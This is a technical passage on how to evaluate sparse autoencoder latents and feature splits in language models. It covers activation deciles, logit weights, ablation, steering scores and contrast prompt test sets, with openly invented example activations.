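Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, measured how interpretability declines as activations weaken. They showed people four passages on which a latent fired, all from the same activation decile, and one on which it did not. Across 105 latents, people picked out the odd passage 64% of the time, compared with 78% in the highest deciles and 20% expected from guessing. People did worse on weaker activations but still well above chance, so it would be wrong to dismiss those activations as noise.

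In a second version, the latent fired on all five passages, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one should be hard to spot. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. A latent that tracked a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is, could produce this result, but then a strong passage should also stand out among weak ones, and Llama did no better than chance at finding those. In the preprint of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rule out the possibility that most latents have a single meaning and are either on or off.

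One response is to remove weak activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) tried this by training latents that could only be on or off, but the mixture of meanings reappeared in latents that fired extremely often.

### When automatic explanations use only the top

Dictionaries contain so many latents that researchers often ask a language model to describe each one, and the description depends on which passages the model is shown. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based on the strongest activations with explanations based on the whole range, and tested both on 100 activating passages (ten from each decile) and 100 non-activating ones. Explanations based on the strongest activations produced fewer false positives but more false negatives, especially on passages with weak activations.

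For one latent, the model's explanation based on only the strongest activations was the concept of a buffer. Its explanation based on the whole range also included words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The broader explanation was 95% accurate for judging highlighted tokens and 93% accurate for judging whole passages, compared with 80% and 74% for the narrower one. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations could easily have mistaken this latent for a child that represented only buffers.

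Wider sampling can also produce worse explanations. For a latent related to food, a description based on the strongest activations was 89% accurate on both tasks. Given passages from the whole range, the model produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 57% and 54%, barely better than guessing. It therefore makes sense to form a hypothesis from the strongest activations and then test it on the rest.

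The test has to include weaker activations too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The explainer is given ten of the strongest passages and five others, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. The explanation is then tested on two of the strongest passages, two chosen with the same weighting and ten random ones, each 21 tokens long.

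In the hyphen example, the five weighted passages would almost certainly include other hyphens, so the explainer would have the evidence it needed for a broader explanation. If it still produced "a hyphen after 'multi'", that explanation would correctly classify both of the strongest passages and about nine of the ten random ones, since roughly nine would contain no hyphen. It would score about 11 out of 14, or 79%, even though it fits only 2% of the latent's activations.

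*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found more generally that mixing top and random examples failed basic tests of whether a score responds to missing or extra labels, while correlation passed. Correlation is expensive to measure by hand because someone has to label many inputs on which the unit doesn't fire. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labelling every input for one neuron in an image model would cost about $600. They needed about 30 times fewer labels when they chose the most informative inputs and corrected for that choice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead has a language model predict from the explanation how strongly the latent fires on each document, including documents on which it doesn't fire.

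Random passages are also poorly suited to testing a claimed split. Paulo and colleagues point out that a given token rarely appears in them, so they can't show whether a latent responds to that token everywhere or only in a particular context. For a hyphen child, the useful comparison is with hyphens in other contexts. Bricken and colleagues added passages to their automated tests in which a latent's top tokens appeared in different contexts.

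### Comparing siblings

Sampling one latent across its full activation range still doesn't show that its boundary with a sibling makes sense. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes incoherent splitting, in which two latents divide a concept, such as mathematical terms, with no reason for a term to belong to one rather than the other. Each latent looks coherent on its own, so the paper's tool for inspecting dictionaries has users compare passages from similar latents side by side.

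A boundary that looks arbitrary may follow a rule the reader has missed. In the dictionary with three base64 latents, Bricken and colleagues found that one preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third seemed to have no rule. Then they noticed that it responded particularly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top passages contained strings that decoded to ordinary text, while none of the top passages for the other two did. The strongest activations were enough to suggest a real distinction. Decoding the strings in a random sample of each latent's activations, including weak ones, would show how far the distinction holds.

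### Missed cases and use by the model

Activating passages cannot measure a latent's sensitivity, because the latent fired in all of them. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes a latent that fires on some instances of "search", "looking" and "quest" but not on others in the same passages. The misses were found only by reading the text around the activations. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) also warns that a latent can look coherent on its top examples but fail to fire on equivalent wording.

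Clean passages also don't show that the model uses the distinction. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, destroying what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the median latent scored higher on their automated test of activations than the median latent from the trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the problem more broadly. A latent for the hyphen in "multi-" words could therefore reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. The latent's effect on the model's predictions is better evidence of use, because the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects.

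## Boosted logits and other effects on the model's output

The quickest way to estimate a latent's effect on the model's predictions is to calculate its logit weights, which show roughly how much it raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest weights are its boosted logits. Latents that result from a split often boost many of the same tokens, so a list of boosted logits can confirm that a latent belongs to a family without showing that it differs from the others in that family.

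### From decoder direction to logit weights

Bricken and colleagues calculated logit weights for a one-layer model whose layer has 512 neurons. The calculation follows a latent's decoder direction, $d$, through the rest of the model:

1. Multiply $d$ by the layer's output weights, $W_{\text{down}}$, which turn 512 numbers into 128.
2. Approximate layer normalisation, a step in which the model subtracts the mean of these numbers and rescales them. A matrix $\pi$ subtracts the mean, and a diagonal matrix $L$ stands in for the rescaling.
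3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix, $W_{\text{unembed}}$, which turns the 128 numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the median score from every score.

The first three steps give

$$w = d\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The fourth is harmless because only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, so a raw weight of 5 means little by itself. After centring, each weight compares a token with the typical token in the vocabulary. A latent with activation $a$ adds about $a\,w_k$ to the logit of token $k$, which multiplies that token's probability, relative to a token at the median, by

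$$e^{a\,w_k}$$

With an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Some autoencoders don't need the first step. In the hyphen experiment, the researcher trained the dictionaries on the layer's output, after the multiplication by $W_{\text{down}}$. Many researchers train on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and they also start from the second step. They often call the calculation the logit lens.

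In a one-layer model, logit weights give a nearly exact estimate of a latent's effect on the output, because only normalisation and unembedding follow the layer, and only normalisation is nonlinear. In a deeper model, the latent's direction also changes the outputs of later layers. Logit weights omit these indirect effects because they cover only the direct path from the latent to the output.

Every latent has ten most-boosted tokens, even if its effect is negligible, so the whole distribution of weights is more informative than the top of the list. For the Arabic-script latent, most weights formed a large cluster around zero. The weights for Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them formed a much smaller cluster at far higher values. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the spread within the large cluster is mostly interference, a side effect of the model storing many features in few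 dimensions.

### Checking the estimate with ablation and pinning

Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could overstate a latent's effect:

- **The effect may be too small to matter.** A weight of 0.02 and an activation of 2 raise a token's relative probability by only 4%.
- **Other latents may already have ruled the tokens out.** If a token has a probability of one in a billion, making it 7.4 times as likely still leaves it below one in 100 million.
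- **The approximation of layer normalisation may be poor.** The real step divides by a number that depends on everything else active at that token. This number is the same for the whole vocabulary, so an error in it changes the size of the latent's direct effect but not which tokens it boosts most.

Ablation tests for all three problems at once, because it uses the latent's real activations in real text. The researchers ran the model up to the layer, subtracted the latent's contribution at every token,

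$$x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

and let the model finish. They then recorded how the probability of each token in the passage had changed. In one short passage where the Arabic latent was active throughout, ablating it made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were larger where the latent was more active. The logit weights had therefore identified a real effect.

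Ablating sibling latents one at a time can understate their combined effect. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the correct one leads by 6 logits, and two siblings each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Removing one sibling lowers the correct token's probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, and removing both lowers it to 88.1%. Log-probability, the usual measure, falls about eight times as much when both are removed as when one is. If ablating a child latent has little effect, a sibling may therefore be contributing to the same prediction.

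Pinning, the opposite of ablation, means holding a latent at a high value while the model generates text, to check whether the text fits the latent's supposed meaning. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and pinned the Arabic latent at the highest activation they had observed. They report that text generated with pinned latents matched their interpretations of those latents. Pinning shows what a latent can make the model do, while ablation shows what it contributes in text where it already fires. Neither method necessarily distinguishes sibling latents. For example, pinning either of two base64 latents would probably produce base64.

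### The base64 split

Comparing logit weights can add to the evidence about a split, as it does for the three latents that replaced a single base64 latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary (ASCII) text.

To identify the third latent, Bricken and colleagues decoded its passages. In base64, every four characters encode three bytes, so the same string decodes differently depending on where decoding starts. For each passage, they chose the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. This could make random data look a little like text, but it produced no text from the top passages of the other two latents.

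All three latents boosted plausible pieces of base64, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". From these tokens alone, they would look like three copies of one latent. However, the digit latent gave much lower weights to digits than the letter latent did.

The reason is that the model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so it would divide "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". A digit therefore can't follow a single-digit token. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so in a random string the next character would otherwise be a digit about 16% of the time. The model can rule those cases out when it knows that the current token is a single digit.

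This is good evidence that the split reflects something the model computes, because the two decoder directions differ in a way that improves the model's predictions even though the autoencoder's training didn't take the model's output into account. However, the digit latent's direction might combine two of the model's features, one for base64 in general and one for single digits, so the model need not have separate features for letters in base64 and digits in base64.

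### "The" in mathematics

In a second family from the same study, the boosted tokens become more specialised. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing. It boosted generic mathematical words, as in "the denominator", "the remainder" and "the theorem". It also fired on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", which makes sense if it predicts the rest of a noun phrase. Its effect on the output explained activations that a description like "the word 'the' in mathematics" would not have covered.

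The dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower versions:

| Context | Words the latent boosts after "the" |
|---|---|
| Mathematics in general (512 latents) | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning (16,384 latents) | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology (16,384 latents) | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory (16,384 latents) | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

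Here the lists of top tokens are enough to tell the siblings apart, although every list consists of words that can follow "the". The change from "denominator" to "dataset" is also evidence that the narrower latents are more than arbitrary subsets of the parent's activations. If the wider dictionary had divided the parent's tokens at random, each sibling would have boosted roughly the same generic words.

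### Subtracting one sibling from another

When siblings boost nearly the same tokens, the difference between their logit weights shows what distinguishes them. The weights below are invented but follow the pattern of the base64 latents.

| Next token | Letter latent | Digit latent | Digit minus letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| zf | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Gp | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| mF | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
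| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both latents have the same three most-boosted tokens, so a dashboard showing only those would miss the distinction. The last column shows that the latents affect "7" differently. At an activation of 1, the letter latent makes "7" about five times as likely relative to "the", while the digit latent makes it about a third less likely.

The two lists must be on the same scale before a researcher subtracts one from the other. If all the digit latent's weights were half as large, every base64 token would show a difference, and most of that difference would reflect only the weights' overall size. Dividing each list by its average over the tokens that both latents boost would correct for this. In the table, that average is 2.0 for both latents, so the column of differences needs no adjustment.

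Interference is a bigger problem because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a few will have substantially different weights for the two siblings by chance. The digit result is persuasive because it concerns a whole class of tokens and has an independent explanation. A researcher with no such explanation could choose a class of tokens in advance, compare its average weight for the two siblings, and then confirm the difference by ablation.

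This comparison would have improved the hyphen experiment, which required, among other things, that the new latent's boosted tokens make sense after "multi-". Some of the parent's boosted tokens, such as "digit" and "person", also make sense there, so the parent could have passed the requirement meant to identify its child. A stricter test would check which tokens the child boosts more than the parent does, or more than the sibling latent for words like "long-standing" does.

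### Testing explanations against boosted tokens

Bricken and colleagues also used boosted tokens to test explanations automatically. They had the language model Claude explain each latent from passages where it fired and from lists of its most boosted and most suppressed tokens. They then gave Claude 100 other tokens and asked whether each could plausibly come next when the latent fired. Half were random, and the rest ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the latent's boosted tokens. They left out the top ten because Claude had already used them to write the explanation.

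On the test of boosted tokens, Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. For the model with shuffled weights, the median was 50%. This is reassuring because the shuffled model had scored better than the trained one on the automated test of activations, even though it had learned nothing.

This test is less useful for detecting a split. Given the explanation "base64 strings", Claude would pick out most of the boosted tokens for any of the three base64 latents, since random tokens are easy to reject. Claude had also seen each latent's ten most-boosted tokens, so part of its success may come from recognising more tokens of the same kind. A version suited to splitting would give Claude the explanations of two sibling latents and ask which latent boosts each token more, using only tokens that the two boost by different amounts.

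### What the direct path misses in deeper models

Most current autoencoders are trained on models with dozens of layers, where the direct path may be a small part of a latent's effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that the logit lens assumes the model's intermediate states use the same space as its output vocabulary. This assumption is less accurate when representations rotate substantially from layer to layer.

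In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often a latent's logit weights show a recognisable pattern. They looked for latents whose most-boosted tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors with which the model represents tokens), and whose weights were concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B met all three criteria. The share depended heavily on the thresholds: in the 9B model, it was about 50% with the loosest they tried and 10% with the strictest. The pattern across layers depended much less on the thresholds. Coherent lists were common in early layers, rarer in the middle, and common again near the end.

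Llama 3.1 8B had almost no such latents in its early layers, but more than half qualified in its last. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and score output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's early latents with its input matrix instead, many matched a coherent set of tokens. These latents respond to tokens that the model has just read. In Gemma, a latent that only detects a token can therefore appear to predict it.

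Liu and Deng then ablated up to 100 coherent latents in each of 16 layers, eight from the larger Gemma model and eight from Llama. Removing one changed the logit of its most-boosted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a latent of similar size without a coherent list changed the same logit by about 0.1 or less. So a coherent latent usually does affect its most-boosted token. But the researchers report only the size of the change, not its direction, so the result doesn't show that the latent made the token more likely. They also tested each latent on the passage that activated it most, where its effect should be unusually large.

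Some latents act mainly on attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to predict which latents would influence particular parts of the next attention layer. Ablating these latents typically changed attention in those parts at least nine times as much as ablating comparable latents did. Two siblings could differ in their effects on attention and still have identical boosted tokens, so in a deep model, matching logit weights are weak evidence against a split.

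### Input and output scores

A latent's boosted tokens may describe what it detects, what it causes, both or neither. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed two scores to distinguish these cases. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent boosts most according to the logit lens.

The input score measures how much the 20 boosted tokens overlap with the tokens that activate the latent. The researchers took between 20 and 100 passages in which the latent fired strongly and noted the token that activated it most in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are also among the 20 boosted ones.

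The output score measures whether raising the latent's activation makes the boosted tokens likely. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and added ten times the highest activation of any latent to the latent under test. From the 20 boosted tokens they took the one that the model now ranked highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and calculated

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

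where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ after the intervention minus $P$ before it. With a vocabulary of 256,000, even a token ranked 256th has its probability multiplied by 0.999, so for any token likely enough to matter the score is practically the change in probability.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and few latents scored highly on both. In roughly the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

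Two latents illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8 of the smaller model, boosted forms of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it never made the model write about that concept. At a high enough strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other latent, in layer 22, boosted forms of "hair". Its input score was zero and its output score was 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

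A child like the "primary" latent could have a clear meaning and a tidy list of boosted tokens, but the list would be evidence only about its input. Even high scores on both counts can mislead. A latent in layer 18 had "contact" at the top of its list and a fairly high output score, but strengthening it made the model write "lenses", a word lower on the list that often follows "contact".

The researchers then tested whether output scores identify latents that are good for steering (changing a latent's activation to push the model's writing towards a concept). When they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the boosted tokens appeared about twice as often in the generated text. This is partly to be expected, since the output score already selects latents that make those tokens likely.

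AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text, is a more independent test. In Gemma 2 9B, removing latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the benchmark's original results. In those results, asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

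### How the strength of an intervention matters

Pinning or steering a latent at one strength shows only its effect at that strength, and another strength may have a different effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the language model Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers like "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a high strength, none did. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative, philosophical style, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

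A researcher who pins two sibling features at the same value might see a difference that comes from strength alone. It would be safer to try several strengths for each feature and discard those at which the writing breaks down. Breakdowns can be missed, though. In some settings, standard checks for loops and abnormal length detected none even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

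The same study gives a reason to intervene on several latents together. Suppressing any one of three latents associated with reflective writing left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of their content with placeholder text. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts when the researchers suppressed the three latents, and in 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model equally far in random directions, so the size of the disturbance doesn't fully explain the effect. The three latents had quite different decoder directions, so they were not siblings in the usual sense, but the result shows that latents can compensate for one another in practice, as in the two-token example above.

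### Boosted tokens that repeat the activating ones

If a latent fires on "primary" and its boosted tokens are forms of "primary", the second observation may only repeat the first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Input to Output* that in shallow layers the logit lens often returns tokens resembling those that activate the latent. The paper gives no figure for how often this happens, but the high input scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers point to the same problem. The boosted tokens come closer to the effects of steering only in deeper layers.

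Liu and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that interprets what activates a latent separately from how the latent affects the output. The agent describes what activates the latent, then strengthens the latent in text where it already fires and describes which tokens become more likely. It then tries to explain how the two are connected. To score a description of the output, a language model marks the tokens that fit it. The score rises for marked tokens that became more likely and falls for those that became less likely. An earlier version had no penalty, so a vague description could score well by fitting every token. Without the penalty, a description of a parent latent would also score well for any of its children.

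The agent produced reliable descriptions of both what activates a latent and what it boosts for 215 of 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The two descriptions had the same meaning for 29.3% of these latents. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, one latent fired on tourism and boosted destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection, as with a latent that fired on "progress" and boosted British forms such as "whilst". Two researchers who independently labelled 40 latents agreed on 70% of them, so the categories are somewhat subjective. Even so, a mismatch between a child's activating and boosted tokens is clearly normal and is no reason to reject the child.

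Liu and colleagues also tried the output-score filter from Arad and colleagues on the 2B model and found that it did not improve steering. They used a different grader, different steering strengths and a smaller model, and they regard their result as compatible with the earlier one. Still, a threshold on the output score that works for one model may not work for another.

A latent may boost the same kind of tokens it fires on because it predicts them. Base64 usually follows base64, so a latent that detects it should boost more of it. To tell a real prediction from an artefact, a researcher can ablate the latent in text where it fires and see whether the boosted tokens become less likely. Sometimes the logit weights are enough to tell. The base64 digit latent fires on digits but gives them low weights, whereas an artefact would give them high weights.

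## Contrast prompts and other texts written to test a latent

Properties of text tend to occur together, so it is often unclear from corpus passages which property a latent responds to. A latent that fires on the hyphens in "multi-channel" and "multi-purpose" might respond to words for quantities, to the word "multi" specifically, or to technical writing, where both terms are common. A researcher can write prompts that change one of these properties and keep the others the same.

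Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, showed that comparing texts that differ in many ways can be misleading. Earlier studies had searched for latents that represent reasoning by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text, but the two also differ in vocabulary, such as how often they contain "wait" or "let". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that differed most between the two kinds of text, and inserted a few of each latent's top tokens into text without reasoning. This made between 45% and 90% of the latents more active, depending on the combination. These percentages include small effects, and the researchers used the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. Still, the effect was large for 23%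 to 66% of latents in the 14 main combinations, so many "reasoning" latents clearly responded to particular words.

### Positive prompts, sibling prompts and controls

A good test of a child latent includes positive prompts, on which the child should fire, and sibling prompts, on which another child of the same parent should fire instead. It also includes controls, which change a detail that should make no difference. A latent that is narrower than its description will not fire on some positive prompts, and one that is broader will fire on some sibling prompts. If a control changes the latent's activation, that suggests the latent also responds to the changed detail.

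The hyphen experiment in *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* used one positive prompt, two sibling prompts and no controls. Its prompts also differ in more than the word before the hyphen. For example, the hyphen comes earlier in "A 3-point landing", and only "I'm a multi-millionaire" is in the first person. "I'm a long-time fan" and "I'm a 3-time champion" would have been closer comparisons.

### A test set for the hyphen after counting words

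Varying the word after the hyphen adds nothing to the test, because the model processes text from left to right and a latent's activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The hyphens in "I'm a multi-millionaire" and "I'm a multi-tasker" produce exactly the same activation. One such pair is still useful for checking the code. If the activations differ, the researcher may have measured the wrong token, or the tokeniser may have joined the hyphen to the text after it.

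The test set below varies the word before the hyphen, the hyphen's position and the tokenisation. All the activations are invented. Latent C responds to hyphens that follow counting words, while latent M responds only to hyphens that follow "multi". Each reaches at most 10 in a sample of ordinary text, and the researcher decided in advance to count any activation above 5 as firing.

| Text up to the hyphen | Kind of prompt | Should fire | C | M |
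|---|---|---|---|---|
| She bought a multi- | positive | yes | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| She bought a single- | positive | yes | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| She bought a double- | positive | yes | 6.8 | 0 |
| She bought a triple- | positive | yes | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| She bought a long- | sibling | no | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| She bought a small- | sibling | no | 0 | 0 |
| She bought a 3- | sibling | no | 2.1 | 0 |
| She bought a 60- | sibling | no | 1.4 | 0 |
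| She bought a multi- (new word after the hyphen) | control | yes | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| After months of saving, she bought a multi- | control (position) | yes | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| She bought a Multi- | control (tokenisation) | yes | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Multi- | control (both) | yes | 3.9 | 4.2 |

C passes 11 of the 12 tests and M passes 8. The difference comes entirely from "single-", "double-" and "triple-". If the researcher had used only "multi-", "long-" and "3-", as in the original experiment, both latents would have passed, and M would have looked slightly better. More sentences containing "multi-" would not have revealed the difference.

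Even four positive prompts are few, since a latent that responded to a random half of all counting words would pass all four about 6% of the time. M might also be a legitimate child with a narrower meaning than the researcher claimed, in which case other children would have to cover "single-" and "double-".

Neither latent fires when "Multi-" opens the text. Both fire on "She bought a Multi-", so the capital letter alone does not explain the failure. The lack of earlier text is a more likely cause.

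The researcher should also run the sibling prompts on the other children. If none of those children fires on "She bought a 3-", the split has produced no child for hyphens after numbers, as happened in run 11 of the hyphen experiment.

The researcher chooses how many prompts of each kind to write, so the proportion that a latent passes does not estimate its specificity or sensitivity in ordinary text. For example, M fires on one of the four positive prompts, but its sensitivity would be far above 25% if most counting words before hyphens in the corpus were "multi".

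### Choosing the threshold in advance

The same activations give quite different scores at other thresholds:

| Activation that counts as firing | C | M |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Above 3 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Above 5 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

A researcher who saw the activations first could choose a threshold of 3 and report a perfect score for C. Someone who counted any nonzero activation would conclude that M was the better match. Researchers should therefore use other text to set the threshold before running the prompts.

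Ma and colleagues used two thresholds to identify counterexamples. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted as a miss only if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Anything in between counted as neither, so a small change in activation could not create a counterexample. Applied to a child latent, these thresholds would leave a prompt like "She bought a 3-" unclassified, because C's activation there is 21% of its maximum.

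### Irrelevant changes that silence latents

Latents often stop firing after changes that seem irrelevant, so a failed control alone is not enough reason to reject a child. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put a noun into the sentence "This is a …" and then added up to five adjectives, so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel". They tested 200 sequences of adjectives and nouns. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone stopped firing, and the share grew as they added adjectives.

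If the child stops firing on the hyphen when "She bought a multi-" becomes "She bought a cheap multi-", it may be no less reliable than other latents. A researcher could check this by measuring how many other latents in the dictionary also stop firing there. If many do, the failure still counts against the child's sensitivity, but it is weak evidence that the researcher misidentified what the child represents.

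In autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations at each token, a latent can also stop firing because others overtake it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* describes a latent that ranked 128th on one text, just high enough to stay active in a dictionary that kept 128. After a paraphrase that preserved the meaning, it ranked 155th and dropped out. Across the dictionary, latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. When testing these autoencoders, researchers should therefore record how far the latent was from the cutoff as well as whether it fired.

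### Tests written by language models

People who write their own prompts tend to think of cases that suit their hypothesis. Someone who expects a latent that fires on counting words will probably try "double-", but may not think of "half-" or "semi-", or may see the result before deciding whether they fit the hypothesis. This is less of a problem for properties with undisputed labels, such as a token's first letter. For other properties, a language model can propose several hypotheses and write tests for each.

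In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in rounds. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, then writes a text that should activate the latent if a given hypothesis is right. The system measures the latent's activation on that text, and GPT-5 decides whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different text. GPT-5 is instructed to propose at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the latent.

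One latent in Qwen3-4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to "can't". For another latent, with a label about locks in multithreaded code, SAGE confirmed that it fired on code in several programming languages but not on a sentence about a door lock. In both cases, the useful prompts kept something the strongest passages had in common ("n't" or "lock") and changed the context around it.

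The researchers compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on ten latents from each of four layers in three models. They had a language model write new sentences from each explanation, and counted a sentence as a success if it activated the latent above half of the maximum across the latent's top ten passages. SAGE's success rate was higher in every layer, by 11 to 55 percentage points. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, it was 67%, against 12% for Neuronpedia. The improvement was smaller when a model used the explanations to predict activations on existing text. The correlation between predicted and actual activations rose by at most 0.18, and in one layer it did not rise.

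The difference is unsurprising, because the test with new sentences does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow. If someone described latent C as "the hyphen after 'multi'", every sentence written from that description could activate it, even though the description omits most of what C responds to. SAGE's own tests could miss the same error. Under its instructions, two or three tests are enough for a hypothesis, and M passed as a latent for counting words after three prompts.

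In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use activations to train the model that writes explanations. This explainer takes a latent's decoder direction and generates several explanations. Another model writes texts based on each explanation, and the latent's highest activation on those texts is the explanation's score. The researchers then train the explainer to produce high-scoring explanations rather than low-scoring ones, and repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

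In an explanation on Neuronpedia, GPT-5 described one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written to fit that explanation, with verbs such as "checks" and "signs", did not activate the latent. SAEExplainer described the latent as responding to film titles containing "Hates", and a sentence listing invented titles such as "She Hates Paris" gave an activation of 12.44. "Hates" is also a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5 had apparently found a real property of the top passages but described it too broadly. Someone relying on its explanation could easily mistake a narrow child latent for a broad parent.

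The two sentences differ in both verb and subject, so it is still unclear whether the film titles matter. The latent might fire on "Hates" anywhere, or only when it is capitalized. Comparing "My dog hates Mondays" with "My dog Hates Mondays" would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing a film title with a different verb.

This latent also shows a weakness of thresholds based on the maximum. Neuronpedia's highest recorded activation for it was 2.969, less than a quarter of the activation on the invented titles. If both figures are on the same scale, a threshold of half the new maximum would be 6.22, and none of the passages Neuronpedia had recorded would count as firing. A threshold based on the median activation in a sample of ordinary text would depend less on a single extreme passage.

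Across six layers in three models, sentences written from SAEExplainer's explanations activated the latent only 27% to 58% of the time, though this was 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points better than the best alternative in each layer. The alternatives included explanations from GPT-5 and Claude. Because SAEExplainer rewards the highest activation, it may favour descriptions of what activates a latent most strongly over descriptions of what activates it weakly.

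Researchers can also use a language model to search for counterexamples to a hypothesis. For latents that had not responded to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro propose what each one detected. The model then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested met the researchers' definition of a reasoning latent. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed. With that many attempts, a language model could probably find counterexamples for many useful latents too, so a researcher testing a child latent should run the same search on a latent whose meaning is well established, for comparison.

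### Sensitivity on generated text

If a latent fails to fire in a test based on an explanation of it, either the latent or the explanation could be at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this problem by not using an explanation. It gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the latent, with the active tokens marked, and has it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate it at all.

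To check the quality of the new passages, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Most failures were therefore due to the latents rather than poor imitations.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most scored well. But of 1,347 latents whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

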